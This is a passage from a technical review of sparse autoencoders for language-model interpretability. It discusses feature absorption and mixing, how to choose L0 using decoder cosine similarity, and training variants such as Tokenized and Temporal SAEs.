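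A strong sparsity penalty can also favour the general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for cases in which specific features such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared direction for fruit. In their model, $k$ specific features are active at once, and $\alpha$ is the size of the part that distinguishes each one from the shared direction. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the shared latent is cheaper than $k$ specific ones when

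$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The formula compares the penalty saved by activating one shared latent instead of $k$ separate ones, $(k-1)\lambda$, with the error from losing the parts that distinguish them, $k\alpha^2$. In synthetic data, the switch to a shared latent came within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. But a token can be only one word, so $k$ is 1 for word latents, and replacing them with a shared latent saves no penalty. In this model, even a strong penalty therefore does not favour merging the latents for different words.

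### Feature mixing in toy models

Feature mixing requires only that features be correlated, meaning that they occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated it with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Their smaller toy model has five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two features on average. One feature, $f_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

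A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, but training moved the SAE away from it. The latents for the four features other than $f_0$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they gained a negative component. These four latents did not mix with one another in either case. Lowering L0 further made the mixing worse, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the true features.

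The larger toy model has 50 randomly correlated features, with frequencies ranging from 5% of inputs for the rarest to 34.5% for the most common. The paper says an average of 11 features are present per input, though the listed probabilities add up to about 9.9. This difference doesn't affect the comparison. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the correct features. At 18, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others. At 5, every latent was mixed, and the latents for common features were affected most.

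With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, 44% lower than the 4.88 of an SAE that used the correct features. Because training minimises this error, it favours the mixed dictionary, and longer training or a better optimiser probably would not fix this. Raising L0 later may not be enough either. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and was raised gradually to 11 still had many wrong latents, whereas one that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features.

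A dictionary with too few latents in total has a similar problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. In the paper's toy experiments, an SAE with one latent for two correlated features mixed them, while an SAE with two latents learned both correctly.

They also measured hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much the original decoder directions changed along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, those parts should move into the new latents. Hedging was far greater in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. BatchTopK SAEs, tested at L0 values from about 5 to 200, showed more hedging at very low L0, but this effect was minor compared with that of dictionary size.

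This result is weaker evidence of mixing at low L0 than we would expect from the toy models. However, the measure may miss much of that mixing, because adding latents to the dictionary doesn't let more of them be active on each token. An SAE that mixes features because too few latents can be active could therefore keep mixing them in a larger dictionary.

### Two features and one active latent

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing can lower the error in a case small enough to check by hand. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. Each feature has strength 1 when present. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input.

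If both latents are pure, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 and loses feature 2 whenever they occur together, so the average error is 0.4. The proof keeps latent 2 pure and points latent 1 along $\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2$, scaled to length one. The average error is then

$$L(\alpha) = \frac{0.4(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the error is 0.308 when feature 1 occurs alone and 0.077 when both features occur, which gives an average of 0.154. The SAE reconstructs feature 1 slightly worse than before and the combination much better.

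If latent 2 can change as well, an even better dictionary keeps latent 1 pure and points latent 2 along $f_1 + f_2$. The SAE then uses latent 1 for feature 1 alone and latent 2 for the combination, with zero error. This is absorption, since feature 2 never occurs without feature 1 in this example. The example shows that a low L0 makes the pure dictionary suboptimal, but the best alternative is a latent for the exact combination rather than a 60:40 blend.

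Real activations contain far more combinations of features than any dictionary has latents, so the SAE has to blend features or represent only the combinations that reduce error the most. The features that always accompany a common word are a good combination to represent, because they recur in the same proportions thousands of times.

### Why the general theorem predicts the wrong sign

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the proof to any number of features at right angles under TopK. They start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The average error $L$ changes at the rate

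$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(\mathcal{A})\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid \mathcal{A}]$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the event that latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but the limit on active latents keeps feature $j$'s own latent inactive. The feature strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$ are positive, so the error falls whenever $\mathcal{A}$ can happen, and training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

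The theorem thus predicts positive mixing between any two features that meet in this way, even if they are uncorrelated or anti-correlated. But when the researchers varied the correlation in the five-feature model from −0.5 to 0.5, they found no mixing at zero and negative mixing below it. The paper explains the negative mixing by saying that correlation determines the sign of the average of $m_i m_j$, but both strengths are positive, so their product can't have a negative average.

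The mismatch is likely because the theorem leaves out biases, while the trained SAEs add a decoder bias to every reconstruction. Suppose feature $j$ has strength 1 on 20% of tokens and its latent is never active. The bias can add 0.2 of feature $j$ to every reconstruction, which matches the feature's average strength. Latent $i$ then needs to correct only for the difference between how often $j$ occurs on the tokens where latent $i$ is active and how often it occurs overall.

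| Share of latent $i$'s tokens that contain feature $j$ | Average amount of $j$ missing, no bias | Average amount missing, bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (positive correlation) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 20% (no correlation) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10% (negative correlation) | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Tilting latent $i$ reduces the error if the tilt has the same sign as the missing amount. Without a bias, that sign is always positive, as the theorem says. With one, it follows the correlation, as in the experiments. In general, if latent $i$ always fires with strength $s$ and the bias is at its best value, the rate becomes

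$$-2s\,P(i\text{ on}, j\text{ off})\,\big(\mathbb{E}[m_j \mid i\text{ on}, j\text{ off}] - \mathbb{E}[m_j \mid j\text{ off}]\big)$$

where "on" and "off" describe the latents. An experiment in *Feature Hedging* supports this explanation. With two independent features and a single latent, the latent learned one feature without any mixing. The decoder bias learned the other with a strength of 0.2, which was exactly how often that feature occurred.

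The selection rule may also matter, because the theorem assumes TopK while the experiments used BatchTopK. Under TopK, a feature is left out mainly when an input contains many features, which is also when other latents are more likely to be active. Some positive mixing could therefore remain between independent features even with a bias. To separate the effect of the bias from that of the selection rule, one could train the five-feature model at zero correlation, with and without biases, under both rules.

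The theorem holds for SAEs without a decoder bias, but real SAEs usually have one, so the experiments are a better guide to which features will mix in practice.

### A recurring cue and a varied remainder

A sparse code can also favour simple features when every latent is pure. Ma and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, model the activation for a piece of reasoning as

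$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that recurs with the same strength $a$, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and how the argument is divided into steps. It is drawn from a normal distribution spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The model assumes an ideal dictionary with one latent for each of the $k$ directions, which are all at right angles to one another.

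As in the "Canada" example, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ sets coordinates smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the rest, so the cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$. For the varied part, the expected squared length that survives is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Suppose $a = b = 1$, with 100 varied directions and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The varied part starts with the same average squared length, but its coordinates are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so it keeps at most 5.4%. With 400 directions, it would keep less than 0.01%.

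Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but it is much weaker. The cue keeps its full strength as long as it is among the K largest coordinates. The share of the varied part that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

With 100 varied directions, this limit exceeds 100% once K reaches 8, so it is uninformative from there on. At K = 64, it is informative only with more than about 1,100 varied directions. By direct calculation for the same normal distribution, the five largest of 100 coordinates contain about 28% of the squared length, the ten largest about 44%, and the 32 largest about 80%. Lowering K therefore removes much of the varied part while leaving a strong cue intact, but the loss is gradual.

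The theorem's most important assumption is that the variation is spread evenly over many directions. SAEs rely on the opposite assumption, that each activation contains only a few of the many features a model can represent. If a piece of reasoning used five strong features out of 100, a TopK SAE with six slots could keep all of them along with the cue. So the theorem applies only to the extent that context is not sparse, which nobody has established for real activations. It also assumes a fixed dictionary, so it describes which latents stay active rather than which ones training produces. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

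Other cues, such as a direction that marks a text as mathematical, would benefit just as much as a word if they recurred with a steady strength. The argument therefore predicts token fixation only if word identity is steadier and stronger than the properties that words share. This is plausible for many words, because activations resemble the unigram activations of their last tokens.

### From merged features to latents for words

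Absorption narrows a general latent by stopping it from firing on some of the words it should cover. The latents specific to those words then carry more of the representation, although there need not be more of them. Mixing puts parts of several features into one latent, which may then fire on more kinds of tokens, so mixing by itself could even weaken token dependence. Comparing encoder and decoder directions, as *Feature Hedging* does, can help distinguish absorption from mixing.

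| | Absorption | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the features | One usually or always implies the other | They occur together more or less often than chance |
| General latent's decoder direction | Stays pure | Contains parts of other features |
| General latent's encoder direction | Gains a negative component of the specific feature | Contains roughly the same mixture as the decoder |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less mixing |

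Absorption and mixing could together produce a latent that points along a word's average activation. That average contains features that every occurrence of the word shares, such as its first letter, which the latent could absorb. It also contains features of the contexts in which the word usually appears, which could enter the latent through mixing. When few latents may be active, such a latent would lower the error in the same way as the single latent for "Canada" at K = 1.

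This is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it directly. The toy models can't test it because they contain no words, only features that occur in random combinations. Two findings from real SAEs are consistent with it, though neither compares different values of L0. *A is for Absorption* describes earlier work in which researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

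*Feature Hedging* describes adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to represent links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Among the existing latents, one for "rel", an attribute used in such links, lost the most of the new latent's direction. It had apparently contained part of the context in which "rel" usually appears.

A researcher could test the inference by training SAEs that differ only in K. For each common word, they would compute the average activation, subtract the average over all tokens, and measure the cosine similarity between the result and the decoder directions of the latents that fire mainly on that word. If the inference is right, the similarity should rise as K falls, and general latents should stop firing on more of these words. The inference would be wrong if the similarity stayed the same or fell, or if the most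 heavily mixed latents at low K fired on many unrelated words.

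## How to choose L0

Training pushes an SAE to merge features when an activation contains more features than the SAE has active latents. The obvious remedy is a larger L0, but how large is harder to determine. Researchers usually compare values of L0 by plotting reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as L0 rises, so the plot shows a trade-off between error and sparsity but doesn't identify a best L0.

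### Why reconstruction error can't settle the choice

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that this plot can also make the wrong dictionary look better. In their toy model with 50 features, SAEs trained at an L0 below the correct value of 11 had lower error than an SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0. According to their companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the latents of the SAE trained at an L0 of 1 had almost no relation to the true features.

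The gap appears even when L0 is only slightly too low. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy model with 20 features, about five of which are present at once. At K = 4, the trained SAE had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for the correct dictionary. Anyone comparing training methods with the plot would therefore reject a method that found the right features.

Low reconstruction error is no more reliable a sign that an SAE has found the right features when L0 is high. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that represents 22 features well. Weakening the L1 penalty raised L0 from 4.4 to 14.7 and reduced the error from 0.0143 to 0.0031, but the share of the 22 features that closely matched a decoder direction also fell, from 77% to 15%.

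### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the decoder directions instead. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions should be less orthogonal to one another. For a dictionary with $h$ latents and decoder directions $d_i$, the decoder pairwise cosine similarity is

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

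This is the average absolute cosine over all pairs. Suppose a dictionary has three latents, for "contract", "clause" and "pizza". If their directions are at right angles, $c_{dec}$ is 0. Now suppose that each latent also picks up some of a fourth feature, "legal text", in amounts of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and that every direction still has length one. The cosine of each pair is the product of the two amounts:

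- "contract" and "clause": 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- "contract" and "pizza": 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15
- "clause" and "pizza": 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.12

So $c_{dec}$ is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.12) / 3, or about 0.16. Without the absolute values, the positive and negative cosines would nearly cancel, giving an average of −0.02.

In a real dictionary, the average absolute cosine between latents can't reach zero, because there are more latents than the activation has dimensions. A better reference point is the average for two random directions, which is about $\sqrt{2/(2304\pi)}$, or 0.017, in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream.

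In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed at roughly the same L0 when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap.

### Running the sweep

The procedure below combines Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method with a check for token dependence:

1. Fix the model, layer, dictionary width and training data, and train SAEs that differ only in L0. Values of 20, 50, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 would cover both sides of the likely optimum. Use at least three random seeds for each.
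2. Compute $c_{dec}$ from each SAE's decoder weights. This requires no text, but a dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so it may be necessary to process them in blocks. Leave out latents that have stopped firing, since their directions no longer affect the reconstruction.
3. Plot $c_{dec}$ against L0 and find the elbow, the point just before the curve rises steeply at low L0. A simple rule is to take the lowest L0 at which $c_{dec}$ is still within the seed-to-seed variation of the flat part of the curve.
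4. Check that value with sparse probing. For each labelled property, select a few latents, such as 16, train a classifier on them alone, and measure its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
5. Measure how far token identity predicts each latent's activation, and how much of that activation falls on a single token.

The probing tasks should include properties that depend on context, such as sentiment or topic. A latent for one word can do well on a task that only requires recognising that word, so such a task would not reveal token fixation.

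A full sweep takes a lot of compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training an SAE with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, eight values of L0 with three seeds each would take 12 days on one GPU. Running one seed across the whole range and adding seeds only near the elbow would take less time.

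### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using three seeds per L0. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. In a separate sweep on 1 billion tokens, they compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU.

| Model and layer | SAE | Tokens | Shape of the $c_{dec}$ curve |
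|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Steep rise below about 200, long shallow region above it |
| Llama-3.2-1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | 500 million | Clear minimum, with the elbow at about 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 1 billion | Minimum at about 200 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 1 billion | Minimum at about 250 to 300, small rise above it |

In the first two sweeps, probing performance peaked near the elbow, at an L0 of about 200. The elbow also seemed to match the peak at layer 12. At layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest $c_{dec}$ was somewhere in the shallow region, so picking L0 by the lowest value would have been less reliable than picking it by the elbow.

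The agreement is encouraging because $c_{dec}$ uses no labels. But the researchers located the elbows by eye, in only a few curves, and no independent team appears to have repeated the sweep.

The first-letter test in *A is for Absorption* gave the best results at much lower values, from about 25 to 100. The SAEs in that test differed in design and width, which could explain some of the gap. The task may also matter, because a word's first letter depends only on the current token. An SAE might still represent it at an L0 too low to capture weaker properties of the context.

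### The L0 of public SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked up the L0 of SAEs listed on both Neuronpedia and SAELens. Most were below 100, while their estimate of the best L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was 200 to 250. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. This is plausible for SAEs of similar width on that model, but less certain for others, because the best L0 can change with the model, layer and width.

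Newer releases also use low values. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* with target L0 values of 10 and 100 at every layer of each Gemma 3 model, and 10, 50 and 150 at four selected layers. In the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google calls 10 to 20 "small" and 60 to 150 "large", so even the large setting is below the elbow that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on Gemma 2.

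In tests on Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. Someone choosing among these SAEs who wants latents that represent context should therefore probably start with the large L0 setting. McDougall and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality, so it's worth testing the choice on the intended task.

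### Projection histograms and uneven thresholds

For a second diagnostic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto the decoder directions and plotted a histogram of the results. A pure latent should have a projection near zero on most tokens, because most tokens lack its feature. A latent that contains pieces of many features will have small positive and negative projections on many unrelated tokens, which widens the peak around zero.

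They made these histograms for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| L0 | Peak around zero | Large positive projections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wide | No separate hump reported |
| 200 | Much narrower | No separate hump reported |
| 750 | Narrower still | Large hump starting above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide | No separate hump reported |

The wide peaks at 10 and 2,000 suggest mixing at both extremes. The result at 750 is harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed, so that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

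This can happen because a trained BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to every latent. Suppose one latent's score is above 3 whenever its feature is present, while another latent's feature is reliably present only when its score reaches 8. With a threshold of 5, the first latent misses its feature at scores between 3 and 5, and the second fires wrongly at scores between 5 and 8. Raising L0 lowers the threshold, which helps the first latent but makes the second one worse.

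*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that some latents in TopK SAEs stopped firing when a text was reworded without changing its meaning. These were mostly rare latents whose scores were close to the cutoff for the top K. An L0 that works well on average can therefore be too low for rare latents.

The histograms combine all the latents, so they don't confirm the explanation for L0 = 750. Plotting each latent separately would show whether the hump comes from a particular group. Until someone does this, the width of the peak is a poor basis for choosing L0, since it would favour 750 over 200.

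### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, so it can avoid the conflict in the example above. At layer 12, the two designs behaved similarly when L0 was low. When L0 was high, $c_{dec}$ rose much less for JumpReLU, and its probing scores were much better. Setting L0 somewhat too high therefore does less harm with JumpReLU.

The learned thresholds fit this explanation. As L0 rose, the shared threshold in BatchTopK fell, while the average threshold in JumpReLU rose slightly and the thresholds varied more from latent to latent. But the JumpReLU recipe also used a different sparsity penalty and let gradients pass through the thresholds to the other weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds.

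In the toy model, the L0 of a JumpReLU autoencoder stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalty strengths. If this also happened in a language model, a plateau in the plot of L0 against penalty strength would be another sign of a good L0. The published evidence for the plateau comes only from the toy model.

### Dictionary width changes the best L0

A narrow dictionary can't represent every feature, so it needs fewer active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by training SAEs with 25 latents on the toy model with 50 features. They expected such an SAE to learn the 25 most common features, an average of 7.6 of which are active per input. $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6 rather than 11. The latents were also purest there, although they still contained parts of the missing features.

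A larger synthetic benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies, averaging 34 features per input. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and found that an L0 of about 25 suited most designs. An elbow found with 32,768 latents is therefore only a starting point for a dictionary of 16,000 or a million latents, and the sweep should use the width of the final SAE.

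### Start high and come down

L0 can change during training. In two toy-model runs, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2, L0 moved steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. Only the run that started at 20 learned the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the mixed latents learned at low L0 are a local minimum, which training can't easily leave. The run that started at 2 had only 5,000 steps at the right L0, so a longer run might have recovered further.

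*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a run that slowly lowered K from 10 to 2, where the correct value was 5. When K was too high, the latents for rare features were the most distorted. At K = 5 all the features were correct, and below that the latents for common features began to break. A schedule should therefore lower K to the target and stop there.

McDougall and colleagues trained models that cover several layers at once, starting with a high L0 target and lowering it over 50,000 steps. They did this to keep training stable after initialising from single-layer SAEs, so their work shows that a falling schedule is practical at scale but not that it prevents mixing.

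Another option is to train one dictionary at two L0 values at once, adding the reconstruction error at a low L0 to the error at a high L0. In the same post, an SAE trained this way recovered all 20 features when the two errors were balanced correctly. This could help when the correct L0 is unknown, but it adds a setting to tune, and the post tests it only on the toy model.

### Tuning L0 automatically

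Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the minimum of $c_{dec}$ during a single training run. Their method starts with a high L0 and changes it by a small amount $\delta$ every 100 steps. It then estimates the slope from the change in $c_{dec}$, averaged over ten steps to reduce noise:

$$g = \frac{c_{dec}^{\,new} - c_{dec}^{\,old}}{\delta}$$

For example, if lowering L0 from 300 to 298 reduces $c_{dec}$ from 0.0210 to 0.0208, the slope is −0.0002 / −2 = 0.0001. A positive slope means a lower L0 gives a lower $c_{dec}$, so the optimiser lowers L0 again.

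The curve is nearly flat just above the elbow, so the method adds a small bias intended to keep L0 moving down. The paper gives the biased slope as $g - 0.1|g|$. But an optimiser that moves against the slope would need $g + 0.1|g|$ to push L0 down, so the sign is worth checking when implementing the method.

Adjusting L0 during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A change in L0 takes many steps to affect $c_{dec}$, so it is easy to overshoot, and an SAE may not recover from a period at low L0. For now, a sweep over L0 values is more dependable.

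Automatic controllers that reach a chosen L0 are easier to build. The one in *SynthSAEBench* raises the sparsity penalty when the running average of L0 is above the target and lowers it when below. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared difference between the number of active latents and the target. Both methods remove the need to search for a suitable penalty, but the trainer still has to choose the target.

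### What c_dec can miss

The method assumes that a correct L0 exists. This makes sense in a toy model, where each input contains a known number of features. In a language model, some features may not be single directions, and there may be no sharp line between a weak feature and an absent one. You would expect broad minima, like the one at layer 5 of Gemma, if a range of values works about equally well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{dec}$ mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where available.

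The right L0 also doesn't guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only three of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common features. This is an unusually hard test because random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in a real model's residual stream, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.017.

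Even a dictionary of random directions can have both a low $c_{dec}$ and a good probing score. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. Random directions give a $c_{dec}$ of about 0.017 on Gemma-2-2B. At layer 12 and an L0 of 160, the best single latent in the JumpReLU version averaged 0.702 probing accuracy, compared with 0.704 for a fully trained SAE. The gap was larger at layer 19, where the accuracies were 0.727 and 0.813.

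At layer 12, the random dictionary's reconstruction explained 46% of the variance, and the trained one's explained 85%. Reconstruction error is therefore useful for detecting a dictionary that has learned very little, though not for choosing L0. Training a version with a frozen random decoder at the chosen L0 would show how much of the probing score depends on the learned directions.

Because $c_{dec}$ averages over all pairs, it is also insensitive to small groups of duplicates. Michaud and colleagues found that in some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Even if 100 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 pointed in the same direction, they would add less than 0.00004 to $c_{dec}$. With many more duplicates, $c_{dec}$ could rise even if no latents mixed different features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses decoder similarity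 to measure redundancy.

Most importantly for token fixation, $c_{dec}$ does not measure which tokens activate a latent. If every latent stood for a single word and the latents' directions were nearly orthogonal, $c_{dec}$ would be close to its minimum, even though the dictionary had no latents for topics or other shared properties.

Word latents can also raise $c_{dec}$ if they absorb a shared feature. Two latents for words that start with S, each made of equal parts word direction and letter direction, would have a cosine of 0.5. A dictionary that depends heavily on tokens can therefore have a low or a high $c_{dec}$, so the sweep needs a separate token-dependence score.

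## Training methods that leave more room for context

A larger L0 lets more latents represent weak properties, but the loss stays the same, so a latent for a common word still reduces it more than most latents for context do. Four published methods change the loss or the architecture instead. Tokenized SAEs look up each word's usual contribution in a table, and Temporal SAEs reward some latents for staying active from one token to the next. Chunk-level SAEs encode averages over many tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries inside larger ones.

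### A lookup vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm's Tokenized SAE keeps the usual encoder and adds one term to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

$W_{lookup}(t)$ is a learned vector for the current token $t$. It is the same wherever the token occurs, and it doesn't count toward the limit on active latents.

At K = 1 in the earlier ranking example, word latents took the only slot on most of the topic's tokens. If a table supplies the word's part, a word latent no longer saves anything, and the topic latent can use the slot on every token of its topic. The topic latent's average saving rises from 0.0012 to 0.0060, the same as at K = 2 without a table. The method should therefore help most when K is small.

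At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents (30 instead of 40). They also continued to reconstruct well at very low L0. Their lookup table adds only one vector per token, so the saving of about ten latents suggests that ordinary SAEs use several latents for a token's usual contribution. Across the GPT-2 layers tested, Tokenized SAEs reached the final error of ordinary TopK SAEs 6 to 10 times faster.

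Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the method on Pythia-1.4B with K = 50. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose when reconstructions replaced its activations.

| Layer | TopK | Tokenized TopK | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The relative improvement is smaller in deeper layers, as expected if activations there depend less on the current word. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, which favours the method that learns faster, although Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

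In one of the GPT-2 comparisons, the ReLU version of the Tokenized SAE mistakenly never learned its table, so its results show only what a fixed table can do. Even so, fewer than 5% of its latents fired on any token presented alone, as in the other Tokenized SAEs. The 76% for Bloom's SAE isn't directly comparable, because that SAE differs in size and training. Dooms and Wilhelm also compared the method with an identically trained TopK SAE and found that the tokenized version's encoder directions were much less similar to unigram activations.

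In a blind study, raters scored 20 latents from each of five SAEs from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Adding a table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU. But Bloom's SAE scored 2.5 without a table, so other details of training can matter almost as much. With only 20 latents per SAE, the difference between 2.5 and 3.0 could easily be due to chance.

### What the table leaves to the latents

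The table mostly moves information about words rather than removing it. The encoder still receives the whole activation, so latents can respond to particular words. The table also covers only the part of a word's activation that is the same in every context, so a latent for "the" in mathematical prose would still reduce the error.

Dooms and Wilhelm's examples suggest that much of the freed capacity goes to short phrases. They sorted 26 latents from one Tokenized SAE by hand, and only one tracked a theme, film plots, through a whole text. Many of the others responded to pieces of words, pairs of tokens such as "shown that", or patterns such as a number followed by "feet" or "meters". They suggest extending the table to longer sequences, which could remove some of these latents too.

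You can also think of the table as a second dictionary in which exactly one latent is active on each token. For GPT-2 Small, it has about 50,000 vectors of 768 numbers, or 38 million numbers. The encoder and decoder of an SAE with 12,288 latents have 19 million. An ordinary SAE that used as much memory as this SAE and the table combined could have about 37,000 latents, which would make it a fairer baseline than one with 12,288. The table takes more memory for models with large vocabularies. On Gemma-2-2B, a full table would need about 590 million numbers, compared with 75 million for an SAE with 16,384 latents. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest keeping only the most common tokens if memory is short. The table added 3% to 5% to their training time.

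Another drawback is that the table gets the token from the text and not from the activation. If a researcher replaces the model's activation at "Paris" with one from "Rome" and then applies the SAE, the table will still add the vector for "Paris" unless the researcher also changes the token used for the lookup.

### Rewarding latents that stay active

A topic usually lasts for many tokens, while a word lasts for one. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use this difference to separate the two. They assign the first 20% of latents to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group, and train with the loss

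$$\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{high} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{all} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{contr}$$

The first term requires the high-level latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and the second uses all latents. The third compares the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbours, half of it is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

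where $z$ is a high-level code and $s$ is cosine similarity. The other half exchanges the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when a token's code resembles that of its own neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts. A latent that is always on doesn't help, because it makes all the codes alike.

Suppose two neighbouring tokens share a topic latent with strength 3, and each also activates its own word latent with strength 4. If all these latents are in the high-level group, the tokens' cosine similarity in that group is 9/25 = 0.36. Moving the word latents to the low-level group raises it to 1. In a batch of two such pairs from unrelated texts, this lowers each half of the loss from 0.53 to 0.31. The method therefore favours moving word latents out of the high-level group, but doesn't discourage them elsewhere.

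Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using K = 20, an L0 low enough for token fixation to be a concern. They then tested how well small sets of latents predict the subject of the exam question a token came from, which question it was, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did significantly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the first two, with little or no loss on the third. The subject result is more informative than the result for identifying the question, because recognising which question a token came from is close to what the loss trains the high-level latents to do.

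The negative examples seem to matter. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a penalty on the difference between neighbouring codes on Pythia-160M, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the question. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy for the question by 11 points but lowered it for part of speech by 10. The distance between the paired tokens therefore affects what kind of context the latents represent.

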